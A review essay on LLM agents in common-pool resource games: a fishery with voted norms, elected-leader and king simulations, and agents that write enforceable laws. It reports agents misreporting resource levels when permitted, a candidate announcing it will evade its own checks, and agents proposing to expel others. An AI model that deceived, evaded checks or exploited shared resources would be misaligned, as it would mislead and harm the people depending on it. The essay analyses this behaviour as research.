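CoopEval's agents knew what every combination of choices would earn, and GovSim's agents knew that the fish left in the lake would double. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a fishery whose agents have to find out for themselves how much fishing the lake can sustain. The agents can see one another's results, punish one another and vote on a norm written in ordinary language. Groups that voted on a norm lasted longer, but watching successful neighbours fish helped little and may have done harm.

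### Why hide the payoffs?

A language model that recognises the payoffs of a well-known game can repeat the textbook solution without reasoning about the situation. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not tell the agents how effort turns into fish or how the fish regrow. The best level of effort depends on numbers missing from the prompt, so an agent has to estimate it from results.

Agents can see the results. According to the prompts, they know how many fish they need each day and that they die if their payoff becomes negative. They also see every villager's effort and total payoff. An agent could soon work out that doubling its effort doubles its catch, but would take longer to learn how much today's catch reduces later ones.

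The story is also still recognisable when the numbers are hidden, because the agents are still villagers who share a lake. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), researchers disguised the rules of tic-tac-toe and another well-known game. The models played about as well as before and often named the original game in their reasoning, so the researchers could not rule out that they were using memorised strategies. In the fishery, a model might likewise remember that overfishing is bad, but it could not remember the right effort for this lake. In the published examples, agents using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, which is not what one would expect if they were relying on a memorised warning.

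### A round on the lake

Ten agents share the lake, and each round has four parts:

1. **Harvest:** each agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches αeR fish, where R is the current stock and α is the efficiency of fishing. It then eats a fixed number of fish and keeps the rest as its payoff.
2. **Punishment:** each agent can name one villager who loses part of their payoff. The prompt states what this costs the punisher.
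3. **Social learning:** agents compare their results with those of others and can change their approach. Learning from people who earn more is called payoff-biased social learning.
4. **Vote:** each agent revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The agents vote, and the winning text goes word for word into everyone's prompts for the next round.

The vote takes two short model calls per agent, so it needs less compute than a group chat like GovSim's. Agents judge for themselves whether someone has broken the norm, because violations have no fixed test.

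Each agent's personal strategy starts as one of eight altruistic sentences, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or one of eight selfish ones, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". Groups start all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock falls too low or any agent starves. Taking too much or too little can therefore shorten survival time.

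### The best sustainable harvest

If S fish remain after the harvest, the next round begins with

S + rS(1 − S/K)

fish, where r is the growth rate and K is the most fish the lake can hold. This is called logistic growth. Few fish are born when S is small because there are few parents, and the stock hardly grows when S is close to K because there is little room left.

The second term, rS − rS²/K, is the number of fish added, which is also the number that the group can take without shrinking the stock. Its slope, r − 2rS/K, is zero when S = K/2, so growth is fastest when the lake is half full after the harvest. Putting K/2 into the growth term gives the best sustainable harvest:

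r × K/2 × (1 − 1/2) = rK/4.

The published value of K is 300. Gupta and colleagues used two growth rates, which they call harsh and rich:

| | Harsh (r = 0.2) | Rich (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best sustainable harvest for the group | 15 fish | 45 fish |
| Equal share for each of ten agents | 1.5 fish | 4.5 fish |
| Share of the stock this takes each round | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| Constant share at or above which the lake eventually empties | 16.7% | 37.5% |

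The last row is r/(1 + r). A fixed effort is less likely to deplete the stock than the fixed quotas that emptied GovSim's lake, because it catches fewer fish as the stock shrinks.

The researchers define efficiency as the actual harvest divided by rK/4 and treat values above 1 as leading to collapse. But efficiency above 1 is harmful only if it continues. The fish population does not grow when the lake is full, so a group that starts with 300 fish can take 150 at once and still have the ideal stock left.

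Because of the same limit, no norm can feed all ten agents from the harsh lake indefinitely if each needs more than 1.5 fish a round. The published parameters do not include how many fish each agent needs, so it is unclear whether the groups on the harsh lake could have survived indefinitely.

### A check with simple programs

Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues ran the fishery with rule-based agents, to see whether it reproduced findings about human cooperation. In these runs, the group norm is a number, the median of the harvest limits that the agents propose. An agent that catches more risks a penalty. Agents also copy one another directly. Agent i meets a random agent k and adopts its strategy with probability

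1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i))),

where P_k and P_i are their payoffs and δ sets how much the difference matters. With equal payoffs the probability is one-half, and it rises as k does better.

When the researchers switched off punishment at round 15, cooperation faded faster and the agents used up the fish sooner. Stronger penalties generally lengthened survival at growth rates from 0.25 to 0.75, a range that excludes the harsh lake.

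This agrees with the experiments on people, in which contributions also fell without punishment, but it is an easier case. The parameter list sets the cost of punishing to zero, so these agents had no reason to leave punishing to others. The researchers also deliberately chose settings close to the boundary between cooperation and collapse, where rules matter most.

Altruistic groups of rule-based agents lasted longest on the harsh lake. On the rich lake, mixed groups did best, followed by selfish groups and then altruistic ones, which sometimes starved. The two types of agent may have differed in how often they punished violations as well as in greed. According to the text, altruists punished more often, but in the parameter list they punish at most 10% of violations, compared with 40 to 50% for selfish agents.

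### What the language models did

The main experiment used seven models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs for each combination of model, lake and starting attitude. On the harsh lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started altruistic. Groups of smaller models overfished early and collapsed whatever their starting attitude. The effect of starting attitude depended on the model (p = 0.012), but this interaction accounted for only 11% of the variation in survival time. Only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, differed significantly from each other.

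Models differed more on the rich lake, where the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation and the starting attitude for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached round 50, so its lead might have been larger in longer runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever their starting attitude. They were in the same statistical group as two of the smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B.

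Some altruistic groups on the rich lake starved because they took too little, whereas overly cautious fishers in GovSim only lose income. For example, an agent that needs four fish a round, has ten saved and catches three would use up its savings in ten rounds and die in round 11, although the lake could have supplied each agent with 4.5 fish a round indefinitely. Smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, but the effect of the starting attitude did not differ significantly between models (p = 0.449).

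Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may have had the same problem. Their harvests settled below DeepSeek-R1's, which the researchers attribute to a more conservative or altruistic tendency. The published examples of norms for the rich lake suggest how this could happen:

| Round | DeepSeek-R1: proposed effort | GPT-4o: proposed effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 or lower |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 or lower |
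| 30 | 0.6, with support for poorer villagers | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties | 0.6 or lower |

DeepSeek-R1 agents cut their effort to 0.6 within ten rounds, while GPT-4o agents took about 30. The paper describes GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, which is true only of the later rounds. GPT-4o's norms set an upper limit but no lower one, so an agent could follow them and starve. DeepSeek-R1's final norm set both limits. It also called for better-off villagers to support two poorer ones, but agents in the game cannot give fish away.

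DeepSeek-R1 may have benefited from the answer format. The prompt calls for a single number with no explanation, so GPT-4o cannot work anything out in writing first, while DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers.

Agreement among the agents did not guarantee a long run. The researchers converted each agent's final norm into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. GPT-4o-mini agents had the most similar norms, but DeepSeek-R1 agents lasted longer on the rich lake.

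### Removing the vote and the view of others

Gupta and colleagues tested which parts of the design helped by removing the vote, social learning or both, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on both lakes. Groups with neither the vote nor social learning lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 overall (p = 0.006).

The size of the samples in that test implies that the overall figure covers all four versions, including the one with neither mechanism. If each version had the same number of runs, the average for the complete design must be about 23.0, which the paper does not report:

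| What the groups had | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and social learning | About 23.0 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The vote added about 11 rounds without social learning and five with it. Social learning added about one round without the vote and subtracted four with it, though either difference could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that groups need to coordinate through either imitation or a shared norm, but their results support the shared norm much more strongly than imitation.

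The effect of voting alone varied widely with the model and the agents' starting attitudes. GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. Groups that started selfish lasted 38.2 rounds, which implies an average of about 21.5 for altruistic and mixed groups. Selfish groups may last longer because their agents fish enough to avoid starving, while the norm stops them from emptying the lake. Gupta and colleagues cite the 38.2 rounds as a case in which voting alone beat the complete design, but the test they report compares it with voting alone across all starting attitudes.

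### Why copying successful neighbours can hurt

Other agents can see a large catch immediately, but the damage to the lake appears only later and does not show who caused it. An agent that copies its most successful neighbour may therefore copy the one doing the most harm.

For example, suppose the rich lake holds 200 fish and α is 0.05 (an invented value). Nine agents fish at an effort of 0.4 and catch four fish each, while the tenth fishes at full effort and catches ten. Together they take 46 fish, and the stock recovers to 199, so the lake can support one greedy agent. If the other nine then copy the tenth, all ten catch about ten fish each in the first round, but only 7, 5.1 and 3.8 in the next three. By the fourth round, each agent catches fewer fish than the careful agents did at the start, and the stock keeps falling.

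When a group takes too little, copying the agent with the most fish can help, because that agent's harvest is closest to the best level. This may be why social learning alone did comparatively well in some groups that started out altruistic.

Agents can also learn to overfish without observing others, since more effort always brings a larger catch in the same round. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people playing a public goods game learned from their own payoffs even when their partners were computer players that chose at random. Removing social learning from the fishery leaves the incentive to overfish in place, which is consistent with the short survival of groups with neither mechanism.

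Following another agent's success can waste a resource even when nobody is greedy and the information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents each had a job left for the final round, when server A could complete six jobs and server B two. The agents had read how server A might recover from a failure. When they also saw a record of one successful request there, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in all 24 trials, so six jobs went through instead of a possible eight. An agent that switched to B alone would have been certain to succeed, but had a two-in-three chance at A.

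All five models tested left capacity unused after such a success. The agents received identical prompts, so nothing distinguished them. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and completed more jobs. Underusing a fishery does less harm than underusing a server, as long as nobody starves, because uncaught fish can breed while unused server time is lost.

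### Ostrom's principles in the design

Gupta and colleagues based the fishery on Ostrom's principles, which Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, found well supported across 91 studies. The language-model runs vary only one of them directly:

| Principle | Its role in the fishery |
|---|---|
| Collective choice | Tested: the researchers add or remove the vote |
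| Fit with local conditions | Left to the agents, who can adapt their norm to either lake |
| Clear boundaries | Built in: the same ten agents share one lake |
| Monitoring | Built in: agents see everyone's effort and payoff |
| Right to organise | Built in: no outside authority can overrule the vote |
| Graduated sanctions | Missing: the penalty is the same for small and large offences |
| Conflict resolution | Missing |
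| Nested enterprises | Missing |

Punishment was available in all the language-model runs, so they cannot show whether it helped. The fixed penalty may even have shortened some of them, because a run ends as soon as one agent's payoff becomes negative. The listed penalty of 10 is more than the most an agent can sustainably catch in six rounds on the harsh lake.

Even for collective choice, the test does not show why the vote helped. A shared norm gives every agent the same target and carries it from round to round, which could help no matter who wrote it. A closer test would give one group's norms to a second group as fixed rules and check whether the second group lasted as long. The same test would apply to the quotas that GovSim agents negotiate.

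## Groups with an elected leader or a ruler

Every villager in the fishery with hidden payoffs had the same rights and one vote, but two other experiments from 2026 give one agent a special role. In the first, candidates with different values compete to set a fishing policy. Nobody has to follow the policy, so the elected leader can only persuade, yet groups with a leader caught more fish than groups without one. In the second, a ruler has little chance to persuade anyone but acts after everyone else and may be able to take all that they leave. Most groups under such a ruler lost the resource.

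### Electing a leader for the lake

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built AgentElect, a version of the GovSim fishery for eight or 20 agents. Each month, the program multiplies the remaining stock by a random factor between 1 and 3, instead of always doubling it, up to the usual 100 tons. When the lake is full, eight agents can take 6.25 tons each without shrinking the stock if the factor is 2, or 8.3 tons each if it is 3. If the factor is 1, any catch shrinks the stock.

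A month with an election goes like this:

1. **Policy:** four candidates each write an agenda that covers their principles, the quotas they would set and how they would enforce them.
2. **Election:** the ordinary agents read the agendas in random order and vote. The candidate with the most votes wins.
3. **Harvest:** all agents, including the losing candidates, privately choose a catch. They know the winner's agenda, but nothing enforces it.
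4. **Discussion:** the leader sees the true figures, reports on the harvest and opens the group chat.
5. **Reflection:** each agent notes what it wants to remember.

Each candidate's prompt gives it a social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. An altruistic candidate sacrifices its own outcomes for others, and a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, itself included. An individualistic candidate cares only about itself, while a competitive one also wants the others to do badly. Ordinary agents' prompts include no such values.

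Faulkner and colleagues compared groups that elected a leader with groups that had no leader and groups that had one fixed leader. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in groups of eight, and GPT-4.1 in groups of 20. They told agents to be honest in half the runs, and allowed them to hide their reasoning and manipulate information in the other half. This makes eight settings, with ten runs of up to six months for each type of group.

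### How much leadership helped

Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish and survived 128.6% longer than leaderless groups. A simple average of the published results for the separate settings gives smaller gains of 43% in total catch and 58% in survival time. This average weights all runs equally because every setting has the same number of runs.

Averaging the eight percentage gains instead gives 45% for the catch and 122% for survival, so the larger survival figure may have been calculated in a similar way. This method gives a lot of weight to the groups of 20, which always collapsed in the first month without a leader but lasted 5.6 months with elections and honest prompts.

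The table shows results for GPT-4o with honest prompts, then simple averages over all eight settings. Equality is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Leadership | GPT-4o: total catch (tons) | Months survived | Equality | All settings: total catch | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 119.8 | 3.0 |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 | 0.79 | 171.5 | 4.7 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 187.5 | 5.5 |
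| Fixed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 170.1 | 5.3 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 140.8 | 2.6 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 100.8 | 1.1 |

Elected leaders' plans sometimes helped mainly by correcting underfishing rather than by preventing collapse. Without leaders, Gemini groups with honest prompts lasted 5.9 of the six months but caught only 114 tons. Elections raised their catch to 213 tons and left their survival time almost unchanged. In groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents with permission to deceive, elections made almost no difference to catch or survival time.

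Overly cautious groups can catch little more than groups that collapse. Under a fixed altruistic leader, GPT-4.1 groups with permission to deceive preserved the lake in every run but caught only 103 tons, compared with 100 tons for a group that empties the lake in the first month.

### Values, plans and the vote

Leaderless groups also have no member with prosocial or altruistic instructions. Their agents talk only after fishing, so they have no plan before the first harvest. The agenda task also includes a statement that the community's goal is to survive by fishing sustainably and sharing fairly. Part of the gain could therefore come from a reminder about sustainability, regardless of who delivers it.

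Groups with individualistic leaders provide some evidence for this, since these leaders' values don't add goodwill to the group. With honest prompts, Gemini groups with such a leader caught 222 tons, almost twice as much as groups without a leader. GPT-4o groups also caught more, but with ten runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. In a published agenda, an individualistic leader proposes a larger quota for itself, but also a total catch that the lake can sustain.

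A fixed prosocial leader produced a larger catch than elections in seven of the eight settings, and longer survival in all eight. The groups also differed in membership, so this doesn't mean that voters chose badly. Groups with elections contain four candidates, and the losers keep fishing according to their own values, while groups with a fixed prosocial leader have no competitive member. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 tons a month and the prosocial one took 4.7.

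The losing candidates also help explain why equality was lower with elections (0.79) than under a fixed prosocial leader (0.97). However, GPT-4o groups without a leader were no more equal than those with elections.

Elections may help mainly by keeping bad leaders out. Groups randomly assigned one of the four fixed leaders would catch about 150 tons on average, compared with 171.5 for groups that vote. Competitive leaders did the most damage, mostly through their own fishing. With Gemini and honest prompts, they took 64.5 tons on average in the first month. The other seven agents would have had to catch well under five tons each to keep the lake from collapsing.

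Prosocial and altruistic candidates received most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none. But the published agendas made the choice easy. One individualistic candidate promised to "create divisions among the other fishermen", and another, with permission to deceive, announced that it would look for ways to evade its own checks. Candidates had instructions to hide their numerical score for social values, but many apparently described their selfish plans anyway. A candidate that campaigned on fairness and then overfished would be a harder test of the voters.

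Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive, possibly because they pressed others into contributing. Leaders in AgentElect cannot coerce anyone, although their agendas often promise penalties. In one discussion, a prosocial leader asks Jack, an individualistic candidate, about a ten-ton catch. Jack answers that taking more is rational while the others hold back, and that only enforceable quotas would change this.

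A leader can also loosen a plan during discussion. After a month in which Jack caught 20 tons, Julia, an altruistic leader, proposes a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack asks for six tons, and three ordinary agents repeat his argument almost word for word. Julia settles on 5.5 tons each, which raises the group's total quota to 44 tons from the 33 she first proposed.

Faulkner and colleagues measured influence by counting how often agents mentioned one another or chose one another to speak next. Competitive candidates scored 63 and prosocial ones 83, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that losing candidates still have a voice. But the count also includes rebukes, so an agent that everyone criticises for overfishing would appear influential.

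### People playing bosses and kings

An elected leader in AgentElect has no greater right to the fish than anyone else. SovSim, the simulation in Borah's study, changes that right. It copies a laboratory experiment that Elinor Ostrom designed with two economists.

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) had people play one round in groups of four. In the common-pool version, the group starts with $120. Each $3 a person takes adds $1 to their own earnings, and the four share whatever remains equally. In the public good version, each person starts with $10, and every dollar contributed becomes $3 for the group to share equally. The possible payoffs are identical in the two versions, because leaving $3 in the pool and contributing $1 both give each member 75 cents.

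Each version has three forms:

- **Equal power:** all four choose at the same time, and in the common-pool version each can take up to $30.
- **Boss:** three "workers" choose first. The boss sees their choices and then acts, with the same limit as the workers.
- **King:** three "peasants" choose first. The king sees their choices and can then take everything that remains.

*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2013) reports that people did about equally well in the common-pool and public good versions when they had equal power, but significantly worse in the common-pool version when power was unequal. Borah reports that human kings took an average of $18.16 from the common pool and $0.63 in the public good version. SovSim uses only the common-pool version, so it tests rulers in the setting where human rulers did more harm.

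### Why the equal version is easy to sustain

In SovSim, four copies of one model play the game for 12 monthly rounds without talking to one another. The pool regrows as GovSim's lake does, and the game ends if less than $12 is left. An agent that takes z dollars earns

z/3 + R/4

that month, where R is what remains after everyone has taken their share. Taking one more $3 unit therefore gains the agent only 0.25 overall. It costs each of the other three 0.75, so the group as a whole loses 2.

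An agent gains little here by taking more than the others. If all four take $15, the pool recovers fully and each earns 20. An agent that takes $30 while the others take $15 earns 21.25, or 6% more. In GovSim, by contrast, a fisher who doubles a ten-ton catch doubles that month's income.

In most rounds, a selfish agent that looks ahead does better by leaving money in the pool. Suppose less than $60 will remain, so that the pool has room to grow. A $3 unit left there earns the agent 0.75 at once and becomes $6 by the next month. Even if the four agents then take that $6 and split it, each gains another 0.5. Leaving the unit is therefore worth 1.25 to the agent, and taking it is worth 1. A GovSim fisher in a similar position gives up one ton now to receive 0.4 tons later.

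This may explain why even small models sustained the equal version. The $30 limit and the payoff formula in every prompt could also have helped.

The models' earnings fit this account. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash each earned exactly 920 in every run. A group would earn that if its agents took $15 each for 11 months, which gives the group 80 a month, and $30 each in the last month, which gives it 40. The runs count as survivals, although the agents apparently emptied the pool at the end. The agents seem to have held back earlier because there were more months to come.

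Borah's efficiency score can mislead in this game because a group can score higher while earning less. The score is the group's total harvest divided by 720, the most the group could take sustainably in a year, and is capped at 1. But the group earns three times as much from money left in the pool as from money taken out. Total payoff is highest, at 1,440, when nobody takes anything, while a sustainable harvest of $60 every month gives 960. In the equal version, GPT-4o groups earned 1,052 with an efficiency of 0.81, and Llama-3.3-70B groups earned 920 with an efficiency of 1.

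### Survival under a boss or a king

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds. The last column shows how much of the remaining pool the king took in an average round of the ordinary king game.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may misreport | King's take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
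| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| All (of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 | – |

A boss can free-ride for a year without destroying the pool. GPT-5 bosses took about $30 a month while their workers took about $9 each, for a total of $57. At those rates the boss earns 25.75 a month and each worker earns 18.75, whereas each would earn 20 if all four took equal shares. The group survived because the workers took less to offset the boss's larger share, as fishers in GovSim would have to do for a greedy newcomer.

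Limiting how much the boss can harvest helps groups last much longer. Among the six models in Borah's main comparison, groups lasted 8.2 rounds on average under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The limit makes the largest harvests impossible, so a pool that starts full can survive a greedy boss for at least a round if the workers take moderate amounts. Borah likens the limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but it does not impose heavier penalties for worse offences.

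The word "king" does not seem to have caused the collapses. Borah repeated the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using neutral labels such as "Agent D", and the results hardly changed. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still lost it almost immediately.

### Short-sighted kings and pessimistic peasants

A selfish king who looks ahead has good reason to preserve the pool. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes it all earns 28 and ends the game. If he takes only $24, he earns 23 and the pool is full again the next month. Taking it all therefore earns him 5 more once, but he loses about 23 in every later month.

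GPT-4o-mini kings missed this. In one published example, the king compares the payoffs from several large harvests and takes $72 of the $78 available, which ends the game. Yet the same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 separate test problems. SovSim's prompts may encourage short-sightedness because they give a formula for "your payoff this month" but no long-term goal, although they do include the number of months remaining.

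GPT-4o kings planned further ahead. They held back for 11 months, then took about $75 in the twelfth, explaining that there was no future harvest left to protect.

Across the 11 models, the pool survived for less time when the ruler took a larger share (correlation −0.86). Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. However, the correlation is partly built into the game, since a ruler who takes everything ends the run. The averages also exaggerate the difference between rulers. When a run ends after one round, the ruler's average is just the harvest that ended it, whereas a GPT-4o king's final harvest is averaged with 11 months of moderate ones.

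The peasants were partly to blame. Judging by Borah's figures, o4-mini peasants took about $27 each in the first round, or $81 together, which already exceeded the sustainable limit of $60. The kings then took $28.80 on average, which left too little for the game to continue.

In their written reasoning, peasants using o3, o4-mini or GPT-5 often explained these large harvests by arguing that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the maximum themselves. Taking $30 is the best choice if that prediction is right, but otherwise it destroys a pool that the king might have preserved. Llama-3.3-70B groups failed differently. Their peasants began by taking a reasonable $15 each, but they still took $9 each after the king's harvest had shrunk the pool to $30.

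GPT-4o kings took $17.40 on average in the first round, close to Borah's human figure, while GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. The resemblance between GPT-4o and people may be superficial, because the human kings played only once, so holding back cost them money and earned them nothing later, while a GPT-4o king had 11 more harvests to protect. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) studied people over repeated rounds, so it is a closer comparison for SovSim. Its data also suggest that unequal power is harmful.

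### Rulers who misreport the stock

Leaders in AgentElect could mislead the group in their harvest reports. After agents asked for 144 tons from a lake that held 100, one competitive leader reported that 56 tons were left. Faulkner and colleagues present this as false reassurance, but the leader had doubled the stock before subtracting the catch, so it may have made a mistake.

SovSim tests misreporting more directly. In its fourth game, the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The king's and peasants' prompts both state that this figure need not be true. Kings from the six main models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. They may have treated lying as part of the game because the prompt explicitly allowed it, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a ruler would lie unprompted.

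Most of these kings understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less. A peasant who wants an equal share of the sustainable harvest would take $15 from a pool of $120, but only $10 if the king announces $80. If all three peasants believe the king, another $15 stays in the pool. Whether the lie harms the resource depends on how much the king then takes. For example, one o3 king announced $80 and took nothing, while one GPT-4o king announced $100 and took $60.

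On average, the option to misreport affected how the money was divided more than how long the pool lasted. The king's share rose from 56% to 65% of what remained, and earnings became less equal. The pool's average survival time fell from 4.5 rounds to 3.8, but this difference could be due to chance. Borah's main text nevertheless describes misreporting as accelerating collapse.

Several of the six models lost the pool within two rounds under an ordinary king, so lying could hardly shorten their survival. Results were mixed among the models that had lasted longer. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not part of that statistical test, fell from 12 rounds to three, and GPT-4o fell from 12 to eight. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unchanged, and o3 lasted slightly longer.

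Permission to lie may also have made kings greedier. Human readers classified 90% of the GPT-4o kings' written reasons as concerned with the group in the ordinary king game, but only 50% when the king could lie about the size of the pool. For GPT-5 kings, the figure fell from 25% to zero. Each percentage is based on only about ten written reasons, but both models' kings also took a larger share of the pool when they could lie.

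## Groups that write and vote on binding laws

Leaders in AgentElect could promise penalties but not impose them, and villagers could ignore norms they had voted for. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta (2026) gave agents laws that a program enforces. The five fishers in GovSim-SelfGovern, his version of GovSim, write laws in Python, vote on them and are bound by those that pass. A law can limit catches, tax savings, pay relief or expel a member. Groups that made laws seemed to do better when fish were plentiful, but almost all of them failed when the lake could not feed all five members.

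### From harvest to enforced law

Each agent needs seven fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if these run out it starves and leaves the game for good. A run lasts up to 12 rounds, and each round has six steps:

1. **Harvest:** each agent chooses a catch, within any limit set by existing laws.
2. **Discussion:** the agents talk about possible rules.
3. **Drafting:** each agent can propose one law, amend or repeal an old one, or pass.
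4. **Trial run:** the program tries the draft on a copy of the game. If the draft breaks a restriction, its author sees the error and can revise it up to twice.
5. **Vote:** agents see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". A majority enacts the law.
6. **Enforcement:** the law runs again every round until the agents repeal it.

Laws can change only catch limits, savings, a common treasury, the penalty for exceeding a limit, and membership. They cannot create resources, so relief for one agent has to come from the treasury or from another agent's savings. They also cannot expel the last member or set a limit that would starve an agent.

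With automatic enforcement, no agent has to pay to punish others, but the program follows the code even where it differs from the author's intention. One enacted law was meant to top up poor agents' savings, but its author forgot to subtract the money from the treasury. The law passed its trial run because nobody qualified for help then. Whenever someone qualified later, the program cancelled the payment.

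### Three levels of supply

Fish double as in the original GovSim, so a full lake can supply half its capacity each round. Rehm varied that capacity:

| Supply | Lake capacity | Lasting harvest per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Tight | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Insufficient | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

When supply is tight, five agents can survive if they save early. They can save up to 40 fish in the first three rounds, and after that they are only 2.5 fish short each round.

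With insufficient supply, the lake can feed four agents indefinitely but not five. Suppose its capacity falls from 100 to 85, 70 and then 56. The group can take 57.5, 50 and 42 fish in the first three rounds and find the lake full after each. It eats 105 of these and saves 44.5. After that, the catch the lake can sustain is seven fish less than the group needs each round, so the savings run out in the tenth round. Even if the group then starts catching more than the lake can replace, only 24 fish remain for the last round, when five agents need 35, so keeping everyone alive takes resources from outside the lake.

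### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs per model at each supply level. The comparison groups could talk but not make laws. The table shows how many of 40 runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 21 (52.5%) | 30 (75.0%) |
| Tight | 2 (5.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |
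| Insufficient | 0 (0%) | 1 (2.5%) |

This measure does not count expelled agents as starved, so a run in which one agent outlasts four exiles is a success.

The improvement with ample supply has a p-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made, so it could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine extra successes. Without laws, its groups depleted the lake within about three rounds. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. At least one agent starved in every Mistral Large 3 run, with or without laws, even though the groups without laws never took more than the lake could sustain.

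### Expulsions that failed at the vote

Rehm attributes much of the failure under scarcity to voting. Across the three supply levels, agents made 2,171 valid proposals:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with a victim named in the trial run | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

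Voters were often right to reject these expulsions, because 317 of the 464 were proposed in runs with ample or tight supply, where the lake could feed everyone. Of the 147 proposed when supply was insufficient, only five passed. In that condition, 118 bills named the agents to expel, and 91 of them would have removed at least two agents when losing one early would have been enough. The other 27 would have removed only one agent each, but just one of these bills passed.

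Agents almost always write expulsion laws without naming anyone, and the trial run then shows whom the law would remove. When supply was insufficient and agents did not use extended reasoning, they voted for their own bills 66% of the time if the bill would remove only others, but 19% of the time if it would remove them too. Even agents that a bill would spare rarely voted for it. In the ordinary runs, 18% of them did, compared with 6% of those it would remove.

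The only success with insufficient supply came from a Claude Sonnet 4.5 group that passed a law expelling four of its five members, including the law's author. Three of those four voted for the law. A comment in the law's code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game.

Failed votes cannot explain everything. Groups with tight supply did not need to expel anyone, yet 38 of 40 failed there too.

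### Reasoning, a dictator and a treasury

Rehm tried three remedies with insufficient supply. The last column counts runs that ended early as having no survivors.

| Version | Survived without starvation | Expulsion laws passed | Survivors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 0.45 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 0.82 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 0.47 |
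| Treasury of 100 fish | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 1.40 |

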